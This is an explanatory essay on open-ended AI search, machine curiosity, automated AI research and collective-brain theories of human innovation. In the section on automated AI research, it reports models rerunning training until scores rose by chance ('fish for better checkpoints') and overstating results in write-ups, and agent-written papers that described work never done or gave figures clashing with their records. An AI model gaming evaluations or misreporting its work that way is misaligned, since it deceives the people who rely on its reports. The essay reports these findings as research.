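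The best argument for human variety is that nobody had to plan it. Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist, noticed that cattle were refusing to enter chutes because of shadows and dangling chains that stockyard workers had overlooked. She attributes her noticing to thinking in pictures. Someone assembling a panel of livestock experts would hardly have known to ask for a person who thinks that way. People also have bodies and lives of their own, so they keep encountering things that nobody chose to show them. Hodel and West note that people with different experiences and values can interpret the same data differently.

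AI developers can also create unplanned differences, as Hodel and West did when they divided their articles at random. But a random share of an archive contains only what somebody has already recorded. To go beyond existing records as people do, AI systems would have to make their own observations in many different places, probably with different senses. Billions of people already do this, and it may become practical for AI systems too.

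Developers can design a new AI system to address a known weakness, then copy it cheaply. If all of a hospital's models overlook skin cancers on dark skin, a developer with enough suitable images could use them to train another model and run thousands of copies, whereas training one dermatologist takes about a decade. Developers can also withhold knowledge from a model. A model trained only on texts from before 1900 would never have learned quantum mechanics, so it could show what someone without that knowledge might invent instead. Physicists can't forget the theory to try this themselves.

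A developer can only target a weakness they know about. Where trusted answers exist, developers can use them to find mistakes that every model makes. An open question has no trusted answer, so a shared mistake looks like a consensus. An experiment could expose the mistake, and so could a person whose experience contradicts it, but another model trained on the same data probably would not.

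## Where does an open-ended system get its sense of what is interesting?

AI systems that gather their own observations have to decide what to look at, and almost everything they could look at is both new and worthless. For example, a pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so a thorough shuffle almost certainly produces an order nobody has seen before. A computer could keep producing new orders for billions of years without finding one that anyone would consider a discovery.

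Researchers who want machines to keep making discoveries indefinitely therefore need a way to separate interesting novelty from the rest. Nearly all their methods rely on human judgement, sometimes in unexpected places.

### Searching without a goal

Most search programs score each attempt by how close it comes to a goal, and the score can be misleading. Suppose a program breeds controllers for a robot that has to escape a maze, and scores each one by how near the exit the robot stops. A controller that drives the robot into a dead end beside the exit gets an excellent score. To escape, the robot would first have to move away from the exit, which lowers the score, so the program keeps breeding controllers that drive it into the dead end.

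Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, took the goal away. Their method, novelty search, rewards a robot for stopping where earlier robots have not. The program keeps a record of past behaviours, and *NOVELEAT*, a project that builds on the method, gives the formula for scoring a new one:

ρ(*x*) = (dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)) / *k*

Here *x* is the robot's behaviour, meaning the place where it stops, and μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* most similar behaviours on record. If the three nearest earlier robots stopped 2, 3 and 4 metres away, the score is 3. The program breeds from the highest scorers, makes small random changes and repeats. Once many robots have stopped in the dead end, stopping there again scores almost nothing, so the search moves elsewhere.

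In the maze, and in a task where a two-legged robot had to learn to walk, Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than a search that aimed for the goal. In harder mazes, the goal-directed search almost always failed. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less it helps to choose each step by how close it gets to the goal. Early electronic computers, for example, depended on vacuum tubes that engineers had developed to improve radios and telephone lines.

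Novelty search still depends on people deciding which differences count. If the researchers had recorded the angle of the robot's wheels at every moment, a robot could have earned high scores by turning its wheels in new ways without leaving a corner. The maze's walls also limit where the robots can stop, so they soon run out of new places, one of which is the exit. On open ground, they could keep finding new places forever without reaching anything useful.

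On Picbreeder, a website from the 2000s, people judged directly what was interesting. The site showed a visitor a small set of computer-generated pictures, the visitor picked the most appealing, and the program produced variations on those for the next round. Visitors could publish their results for others to continue. One line of pictures led from something like an alien's face to a car, as the eyes turned into wheels. Nobody trying to make a picture of a car would have started with the face, but visitors only had to notice that each new picture was worth keeping.

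Having people choose works because they can recognise something interesting without being able to define it, but it is slow. If each choice takes ten seconds, a million choices take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Automatic searches often evaluate far more than a million candidates.

### Formulas for curiosity

A formula could make these choices much faster than people. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes one based on learning. A system records everything it observes and spends part of its computing power looking for shorter ways to describe the record. Whenever it finds one, it earns a reward proportional to the number of bits saved. It then learns to choose actions that lead to more of these rewards. In symbols,

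*I(D, O(t))* ∝ ∂*B(D, O(t))*/∂*t*

where *B* is higher the fewer bits an observer *O* needs at time *t* to describe the data *D*. Schmidhuber calls *B* beauty and its rate of increase, *I*, interestingness.

For example, a year of tide measurements might take 10,000 bits to store. An observer who notices that the tides follow the moon might need only 6,000, and would be rewarded for the 4,000 bits saved. Once the observer has learned everything it can about the tides, they become boring. A dark room is boring from the start because there is nothing to learn. A screen of random dots is too, because the observer can't learn to predict them. Compression progress measures how fast the observer is currently learning the structure in some data, while epiplexity is the total amount of structure it can learn.

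Schmidhuber argues that any intelligent system with goals should try to compress its observations, because patterns in the past usually help to predict the future. If that is right, an AI system could be curious without any human input. He also applies the idea to art, music and jokes, but deliberately leaves out pleasures such as a hot bath on a cold day. That excludes much of what people care about. For example, a drug that stopped migraines by a familiar mechanism would bring great relief, even though it would barely improve the system's ability to compress its observations.

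The rule can also lead a system to keep learning trivial things endlessly. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement takes some learning, so a system that rewards learning will keep rewarding new arrangements.

POET, a system from 2019, used difficulty as its guide to what was interesting. It trained simulated walkers, each on its own terrain. It repeatedly made small changes to the terrains, discarded those that were too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and trained the walkers on the rest. It also occasionally tried walkers on one another's terrain. Hughes and colleagues explain that these transfers eventually let walkers cross terrain they could not have mastered by training on it directly. For example, a walker might learn to jump gaps on one terrain and then need that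 skill on another.

POET can only vary the features its designers included, such as gaps and slopes. Once the walkers can cross every terrain those features allow, they have nothing left to learn. Hughes and colleagues describe a similar slowdown in AdA, a DeepMind agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month.

### Borrowing taste from a language model

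OMNI gets its sense of what is interesting from a language model. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on enough of their writing can predict which task a person would find worth learning next.

The researchers tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft. They chose 15 tasks they considered interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe, and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting six pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 impossible ones. The program gave the agent more practice on tasks where its learning progress, the recent change in its success rate, was greatest. It then used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to sort the tasks into interesting and boring, and cut the weight of the boring ones to a thousandth.

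An agent that practised tasks at random learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks. An agent that used learning progress alone learned 9, and OMNI, which added GPT-3's judgement, learned 14. Since the researchers had decided which tasks were boring, this partly measures how well GPT-3 agreed with them. But OMNI also learned more tasks when the boring ones were included, 82 out of 105 compared with 55 for learning progress alone. Human taste was therefore a useful guide to learning, at least in a game that people had designed so that simple tools lead to better ones.

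In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 invented tasks, such as slicing a potato, and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had succeeded. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when the program drew new tasks at random and selected among them by learning progress. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) added a check on each new task. The program finds the most similar tasks it has already tried, and a model judges whether the new one is different enough to be worth keeping.

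Zhang, Lehman and colleagues expect such a judge, like other imperfect verifiers, to become unreliable if another system trains against it. They propose having people rate the model's choices and retraining it as often as necessary. So OMNI can start with a sense of what is interesting drawn from the archive, but it may need new human input to keep that sense accurate when another system trains against it.

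### Interesting to whom?

Hughes and colleagues put the observer into the definition of open-endedness itself. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, theorems or strategies for a game. After seeing the first *t* of them, an observer tries to predict a later one, number *T*. The loss *ℓ(t, T)* measures how wrong the prediction is. The system is novel if

for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* with E[*ℓ(t, T′)*] > E[*ℓ(t, T)*]

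In words, if the observer stopped learning at any point, something harder to predict would always lie further ahead. The system is learnable if

for every *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[*ℓ(t′, T)*] < E[*ℓ(t, T)*]

which means that seeing more of the series always makes a given later artifact easier to predict. An open-ended system meets both conditions. With invented numbers, an observer's expected losses might look like this:

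| Designs already seen | Loss on design 20 | Loss on design 30 | Loss on design 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The losses rise along each row, because later designs are harder to predict, and fall down each column, because experience helps.

A television that shows only static fails the test. At first the observer learns how often each shade of grey appears, but after that every frame is as unpredictable as the last, so there is no further novelty. A television that keeps switching to random channels stays surprising, but it isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

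Interest enters the definition only implicitly, through the loss function, because the observer has to decide which features of an artifact are worth predicting. A program that paints the same aeroplane in ever more intricate patterns could be open-ended for an artist who tries to predict the colours, but an engineer who tries to predict fuel consumption would learn everything from the first design. The observer has to choose the loss function before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, as Hughes and colleagues point out, an observer could ignore what the system produces and make up something more interesting.

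The mathematics works with any observer, but the researchers give priority to human observers. They want AI to produce things that are valuable to people, and that requirement also narrows an otherwise impossibly large search. Safety is another reason, because people can't supervise what they don't understand. A superintelligence with a better memory than people have might find its own work open-ended long after they could no longer follow it.

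An open-ended system may be its own observer. AlphaGo, for instance, learned from the surprising moves it discovered while playing against itself, and a person can have a series of insights, each of which leads to the next. If a system could never observe itself, no lone inventor could count as open-ended either. But a system that observes only itself may miss large gaps in what it has explored. Researchers later looked for weaknesses in Go systems modelled on AlphaZero, using another program rather than a person as the outside observer, and found winning strategies that amateurs could learn.

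### Who sets the score?

Newer systems use language models to propose changes to computer programs and an automatic score to decide which changes to keep. With Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, people supply a problem, a starting program and code that scores solutions. A language model suggests edits, and the best-scoring programs become the starting points for further edits. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. People had already decided that saving a multiplication was worthwhile.

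The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to itself. It is a programming agent that edits its own code, and it keeps a branching collection of earlier versions so that a new line can start from any of them. This resembles Picbreeder, except that test scores replace the visitors. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, describe these systems and several that followed:

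| System | What it changes | What decides whether a change is good |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms and other code | An automatic score for each program |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | Scores on two sets of programming tasks |
| Autoresearch (2026) | Training code for a small language model | Training loss or efficiency |
| AIDE² (2026) | Tools and instructions for an agent that runs experiments | Scores on separate tests |
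| Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher (2026) | Ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision | The strong model's performance |

People chose the goal and the scoring method for every system in the table. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves parts of its search process fixed, so it can change how it writes programs but not the criteria for judging them.

Within those limits, the results are good. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that Autoresearch, built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that together cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes himself. In a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, Prime Intellect gave agents a well-tuned starting program and told them only that a better method existed. According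 to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents beat the human baseline.

An agent with a fixed score can try 700 ideas and throw away 680. It doesn't have to predict which ideas are promising, because a computer can test each one in minutes. Researchers whose experiments take months need much better judgement about which ideas to try.

### Can AI judge what is worth pursuing?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen this method, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after correcting for slower training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, despite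 the one claimed in its write-up.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. The purpose recorded in Fable 5's notes was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would therefore have to check everything the models reported.

The test doesn't isolate taste, because people had already chosen the goal and the measure of success. Carrying out a good idea was evidently difficult too, since newer models that had probably read the human paper still failed to match its result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the published method but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

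Kirgis and colleagues tested judgement more directly. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. On a six-point scale, the agents' two papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

The agents' initial ideas were much like those of the human researchers, and they did all the programming without help, but they made poor decisions about what to do next. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up when the tests failed, and never seriously returned to them. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget unspent.

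AI reviewers had flagged many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most serious, including hand-picked data. But they mixed these with minor complaints, and the agents lacked a sense of which criticisms mattered, so they gave them all similar weight. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

The study covers only two papers, and its reviewers knew an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. Other tests give similar results. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories proposed follow-ups to their own work and listed conditions that a good paper must meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met all the conditions. 114 of the papers also failed an integrity check, most often because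 they described work the agent never did or reported numbers that conflicted with its records. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent based on the older GPT-5 beat the existing methods in only one of 15 attempts, though that attempt also beat the human researchers' solution.

Evidence from inside the companies points the other way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November 2026 assessment by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic's statement that people now make less than 10% of decisions about research direction.

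But faster programming and more experiments could speed up research even if people still choose the ideas. A count of decisions also treats them all as equal, though someone who makes only one decision in twenty may still set the overall direction. At the end of November, the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) stated that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

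The mathematical proofs of October and November 2026 are stronger evidence that AI can find new ideas. However, mathematicians had identified those problems as important long before, one of them in 1859. AI seems to be much better at solving chosen problems than at choosing them, though the experiments on research judgement tested few models and may soon be out of date.

### Does AI need human taste?

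A sense of what is interesting can guide a search by suggesting which odd results will lead to further discoveries. It can also determine whether the final result was worth finding.

Human taste helps guide a search but is probably not essential. Biological evolution has no taste, yet it produced wings, eyes and the human brain, and Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended. Without taste to guide it, however, evolution needed billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. An AI system might find its own ways to guide a search more efficiently. AlphaZero learned which positions were promising from the results of its games, and a research system could likewise learn which questions tend to lead to further discoveries.

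That kind of learning needs feedback, which can take a long time to arrive. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for more than two thousand years before anyone used them to encrypt messages. A system that inherits human taste starts with what people have learned from such histories, including their prejudices about which questions are respectable. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might provide a faster signal for training. But their reviewers saw only bad papers, so the study can't show whether they would recognise a good one.

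Whether a discovery was worth making depends on whom it is for. A system that followed Schmidhuber's rule could prove many theorems about patterns that no person cared about. These would be discoveries by the system's own standard, and calling them worthless would only mean that they were worthless to us. But if the system is supposed to cure diseases or write novels that people enjoy, its success depends partly on how people respond, however intelligent it is.

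A language model can predict many of those reactions from past writing. But people's interests change in response to what they see. Before photography, a portrait painter could impress people with a close likeness. Cameras made likenesses cheap, and many painters turned to light, colour and abstraction. An AI system that produced thousands of new kinds of art or technology would change tastes too, so it would have to keep finding out what people thought of the results.

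## How do human societies innovate, and what changes when AI takes part?

The painters who turned to light and colour after the invention of photography saw one another's pictures, copied what they liked and changed it. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that most inventions come about in a similar way. They compare a society to a brain, in which no single neuron produces a thought, and argue that innovation depends more on how people learn from one another than on a few geniuses.

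They describe three sources of new ideas. The first is luck. Charles Goodyear accidentally let rubber touch a hot stove and found that it became tougher instead of melting. He saw why this mattered because a rubber company had already told him about its problems with the material. The second is combining existing ideas, which may explain why people often make the same discovery independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had read some of the same books and travelled among islands before each thought of natural selection. The third is gradual improvement. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan.

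How fast a society innovates depends on how many people its members can learn from, how accurately they copy, and how much their results vary. Most variations are mistakes, but people tend to copy whoever is most successful, so a few lucky mistakes can spread. In the LSE press release *our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna says that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart".

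Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they rely on selected examples, since nobody has analysed a random sample of inventions. They also cite data showing that larger cities produce more patents per person. That fits the theory, but large cities may attract people who were already inventive.

### Henrich's model

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out part of the theory mathematically. Imagine that *N* people are learning to make fishing nets, and that each copies the best net-maker of the previous generation. A typical learner falls short of that teacher by an amount α. The results vary by an amount β, so now and then a learner does better than the teacher, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies that person instead. In each generation, average skill changes by

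−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from picking the best of *N* learners, and the constant 0.577 comes from the bell-like curve Henrich uses for the learners' results. If α is 7 and β is 1, a population of 1,000 gains about 0.5 points of skill per generation, while a population of 500 loses about 0.2.

Skill therefore grows only if

*N* > exp(α/β − 0.577)

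The threshold is about 227 learners for a skill with α/β = 6 and about 616 for a harder one with α/β = 7. Because the gain depends on the logarithm of *N*, doubling the population adds 0.69 × β to the gain, whether the population starts at 500 people or 5 billion.

### Did Tasmania lose its skills?

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items, while people on the mainland had almost all of those and hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago, while stone tools had improved slightly.

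Henrich thinks isolation left too few learners to sustain the hardest skills but enough to keep improving the easy ones. He estimates that 800 to 1,000 people would have been learning any given skill. By his formula, 800 learners can sustain skills with α/β up to about 7.3.

Other researchers had suggested that tools such as fishing gear were not worth making in Tasmania's cold climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a colder place and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice as large as Tasmania's, and they had contact with larger groups to the north.

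Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its account of Tasmania. They argue that bone points are the only objects the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that anyone could make one by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. Yet the Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If this is right, it contradicts the model, which predicts that the hardest skills disappear first. Henrich had argued that it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never developed the tools their neighbours used. But tools they never developed would be weaker evidence for a theory of loss than tools they gave up.

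Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best person available. In their simulations, population size makes no difference if everyone learns only from a parent. Henrich had considered learners who sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy a parent. This mixture slows the change in skill but doesn't move the threshold. Together, these results suggest that population size matters in the model only if at least some learners seek out better teachers.

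The evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside other explanations, such as how risky the environment was. Only two, both of food-producing societies, found that larger populations had more complex tools. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, also found that population matters much less if complexity means how far a tool's parts depend on one another. So Tasmania is doubtful support for the theory, but the mechanism could still be real, and researchers can test it in a laboratory.

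### Group size and connections in the laboratory

Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes a 2013 experiment, published in *Nature*, in which Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2 to 16. The players made virtual arrowheads, which were easy, and fishing nets, which were hard. Larger groups lost skills less often and improved their designs more often. However, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups had done worse.

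Muthukrishna and Henrich describe an experiment closer to the Tasmanian case. It began with a generation of experts, and skill then fell faster, and to a lower level, when learners had fewer people to copy. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite result from a later experiment with paper planes. Later generations' planes flew farther when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four. The researchers suspect that more examples overloaded people's memory. That would be much less of a problem for a computer.

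How a group is connected can matter as much as its size. In Derex and Boyd (2016), *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, players looked for a remedy for a virus by combining three ingredients at a time. Two of the 56 possible combinations unlocked a new ingredient, and each began a separate line of discoveries. Players could go beyond the third discovery on either line only by combining the third discoveries from both.

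In the experiment, 144 students worked in groups of six, and each had 72 attempts. In half the groups, everyone could see everyone else's remedies. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs, and from the 36th attempt a member of one pair occasionally visited another pair.

| Share of groups that reached | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| The third discovery on line A | 50% | 92% |
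| The third discovery on line B | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. But as soon as someone made progress on one line, the others copied it, and going back to the start of the other line would have lowered their scores. On average, the fully connected groups found their best remedy after 35 attempts. The pairs had time to advance along different lines before they met, and every group that reached both third discoveries went on to combine them.

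Derex and Boyd designed the task so that progress required combining two lines, and players could easily acquire each other's discoveries. In an earlier experiment they cite, better-connected groups did better, but players could jump to any solution at any time. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups also forget things. Derex and Boyd therefore expect the best arrangement to lie between isolation and full connection. Later simulations, including those in *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), support this.

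### What AI changes

*Machine Culture*, a 2023 paper by Levin Brinkmann, Henrich and others, extends this research to AI. Culture evolves because people produce variations, pass them on and choose among them, and machines now take part in all three processes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives an example of each: models generate new works, chatbots pass on knowledge from their training data, and recommendation systems influence whom people learn from.

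In Henrich's formula, AI's obvious advantage is accurate copying. A developer can duplicate a trained model with no loss of skill, whereas every apprentice has to start from the beginning. But if every copy is perfect, α and β are both zero, so skill stays the same. It can rise only if the copies try different things. A thousand copies that tend to make the same guess also count as far fewer than a thousand learners, just as the nine models described earlier counted as only about two independent votes.

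AI can also affect how people learn. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, compare people who take suggestions from AI but do most of the work themselves with people who let AI do most of it. In one simulation, they assume that light use reduces the typical learning error, α, by 20% and the variety, β, by 5%, while heavy use reduces both by 50%. Putting those figures into Henrich's formula, again with α = 7, β = 1 and 1,000 learners, gives:

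| Use of AI | Average learner's shortfall from the teacher | Change in skill per generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | +0.5 |
| Light | 5.1 | +1.5 |
| Heavy | 3.2 | +0.2 |

Heavy users of AI do best as individuals, but their society improves most slowly because it rarely produces someone much better than the last teacher. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, a population of heavy users was ahead at first, but a population of light users overtook it after 18 generations. When people could choose how much to use AI, they copied whoever was doing better, so heavy use spread through the whole population. Light use prevailed only when people did about nine-tenths of their learning within their own group.

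The percentages are assumptions, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model has little quantitative evidence behind it. Whatever the percentages, the formula implies that AI can speed up progress in an already improving population only if it reduces copying error by a larger percentage than it reduces variety. If AI cut copying error (α) by 20% and variety (β) by 40%, the population in the table would start to lose skill.

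These figures are also per generation, not per year. A new version of an AI system can learn from the last one within days, so small gains could still add up quickly. The model includes AI only as an aid to copying, although AI can also make discoveries of its own.

A chatbot that a billion people consult could also connect groups too tightly. If it recommended the most successful remedy to everyone in Derex and Boyd's experiment, nobody would explore the other line. But a well-designed system might avoid this problem. People abandoned the weaker line because it lowered their scores, whereas a program such as the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps older versions and can return to them. An AI system given both groups' notes might also combine the two lines before the groups met.

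### An idea that people did not find

In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would keep an idea that came from a machine. Each of 1,155 people made ten moves through a network of points, where every link raised or lowered their score. Someone who avoided losses could collect up to 200 per move, or 2,000 in total. Accepting three early losses of 50 gave access to links worth 400, for a total of up to 2,650.

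The researchers created 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three first-generation players were machines that had learned the task by trial and error, without human examples. Each person in later generations chose a player from the previous generation to learn from. They could see the players' scores but not which ones were machines.

In the all-human populations, only one of 600 people discovered the better strategy, and 14 of the 15 populations never had it. The strategy spread to people in every population that began with machines. Nine of these populations kept it in every later generation, after the machines were gone, and the other six lost it, much as Henrich's model would predict for a group of eight. People applied the strategy to networks they had never seen, and about 30% to 50% of them described it in writing.

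The result depends on the strategy falling within a narrow range of difficulty. In pilot studies, people found simpler strategies on their own and could not learn or pass on more complicated ones. They also had only a few minutes to practise, while the machines trained on 1,000 networks. Still, the experiment shows that the novelty can come from the machine. Go players have likewise learned from AlphaGo. The people in the experiment preserved and spread the strategy, but a computer could have stored it too.

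### Mixed groups of people and AI

Other experiments have found that people can improve a group of AI agents. In Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and after each guess saw a score for how close it was in meaning. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each new player saw the best guess so far. The researchers took the best score in each round and averaged these over all the games:

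| Group | Average best score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 only | 64.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 65.3 |
| Both models | 72.8 |
| People and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 |

Mixing two models helped, but replacing half the AI players with people helped about three times as much. Gemini kept guessing words close to the hint, even when the hint was poor, and only 37% of the words in its games were distinct. People switched to other subjects when they weren't making progress. When Gemini played alongside people, its guesses became more varied and scored higher, while the people's scores hardly changed.

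All-human groups started more slowly but had caught up with the mixed groups by the last two rounds. So the models helped people find good words sooner, and people kept the models from getting stuck. However, the word game favours people. The models received little more than a request for one word, and a program with access to the scoring system's data on word meanings could probably have worked out the answer from a few scores. The result shows a weakness in how these two models search, which better instructions or training might remove.

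An experiment with stories had less clear results. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged storytellers in a five-by-five grid. In each of 25 rounds, each storyteller chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. The first story was about a man called John whose cat had his missing key. People kept returning to John and the key, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, soon dropped them and moved towards themes of dreams and the cosmos.

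The AI-only stories began as the most varied but became more alike, while the stories from people and AI together became more varied and ended slightly ahead. Yet human judges gave the AI-only stories an average of 3.6 out of 5 for creativity, compared with 2.5 for the all-human stories and 2.3 for the mixed ones. The measure of variety compared the words in the stories, so two stories with the same plot could count as different. The experiment also had only one grid of each kind, so chance is hard to rule out. It suggests that people can add variety to AI's output, but the judges did not rate the mixed stories as more creative.

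### Does the collective have to be human?

Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* describes a talk in which Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligent, because they can do things that no individual can. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine superintelligence as a machine apart from people. On this view, AI is another way to connect people and extend what they do together. His example was postwar Japanese factories, where workers who received well-chosen information about the wider production process became better at improving their own part of it. He argues that AI systems cut off from people would be dangerous, because they would lack corrective feedback, and useless, because they would play no part in human production.

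The collective-brain theory explains how a well-organised group can achieve what no member could alone, and why adding AI to such a group might be more productive than building a machine to work alone. But it does not show that the group must include people. A company made up of AI agents would also be a collective, and it could get feedback from laboratories, markets and machines.

Henrich's formula requires many learners whose results vary and a way to recognise and copy the best, but the learners need not be human. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports that language-model agents in a simulated world without people built on one another's creations and formed institutions. This happened only when the agents had limited abilities, faced pressure from their environment and could leave lasting artifacts for others. Otherwise, their societies collapsed or stopped developing. The agents' models had learned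 from human writing, so the result is evidence that this process can work without living people, but not that it can work without the archive of human writing.

A superintelligence might not need a large population. Henrich assumes that α is positive because most skills are too hard for a learner to improve on reliably, but he notes that this may not hold for very simple skills, where an ordinary learner can work out how to do better than the teacher. If α is negative, skill grows even with a single learner. AlphaZero's self-play worked roughly like this, without a society to learn from. Many subjects that are hard for people might be simple enough for a superintelligence that α would be negative.

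Knowledge matters for people too. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025) used simulations and an experiment in which 1,243 people made new things by combining old ones. It found that knowing which combinations make sense helps people search, especially when they also learn from others. Being smart may therefore matter more than Muthukrishna's advice suggests, and an AI system that knew far more than any person could succeed with fewer attempts.

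Greater knowledge helps less when nobody can predict what will work and each test takes years, as with a new way to teach children or organise a city. In such cases, α may stay positive even for a superintelligence, and many separate attempts would still be valuable. People already make such attempts in thousands of places, for their own reasons. Under the theory, an AI system has a reason to learn from them, but it would have the same reason to learn from machines whose attempts were equally varied.

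## Do people who use AI keep thinking independently?

An AI system can learn little from people's separate attempts if everyone is already following its advice. Their writing could also become less useful to it, through a loop that *Doom Researching* (2026) describes. A language model tends to give answers near the middle of what people have written. People who rely on it mostly read such answers, so what they publish also moves toward the middle. The next model trains on their writing and covers a narrower range. Developers can't simply filter this text out with an AI detector, because people can take ideas from a model and still write the words themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about those films without its help.

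### Better stories that are more alike

The best-tested step in this loop is the one from a model's suggestions to what people write. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence adventure stories for young readers. Some had no help. Others could ask GPT-4 for one story idea or for up to five, and nearly nine in ten of them did. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Compared with the unaided stories, the results were:

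| Ideas available | Novelty | Usefulness (such as being publishable) | Similarity to the group's other stories, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | +5.4% | +3.7% | +0.87 points |
| Up to five | +8.1% | +9.0% | +0.72 points |

The rise in similarity is modest, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores for stories written without AI. Quality improved mainly for people who had done poorly on a creativity test, while the most creative writers gained little.

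Ratings for novelty could rise even as the stories became more alike because each reader saw only six of them and couldn't tell how common a plot was across the whole set. Doshi and Hauser call this a social dilemma, since each writer does better by using AI but together they produce a narrower range of stories. Their set-up may have made the stories more similar, because GPT-4 received the same one-sentence request from everyone who wrote on a given topic. People who can talk to a chatbot freely might steer it toward their own ideas, or they might borrow more from it.

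### Wording or ideas?

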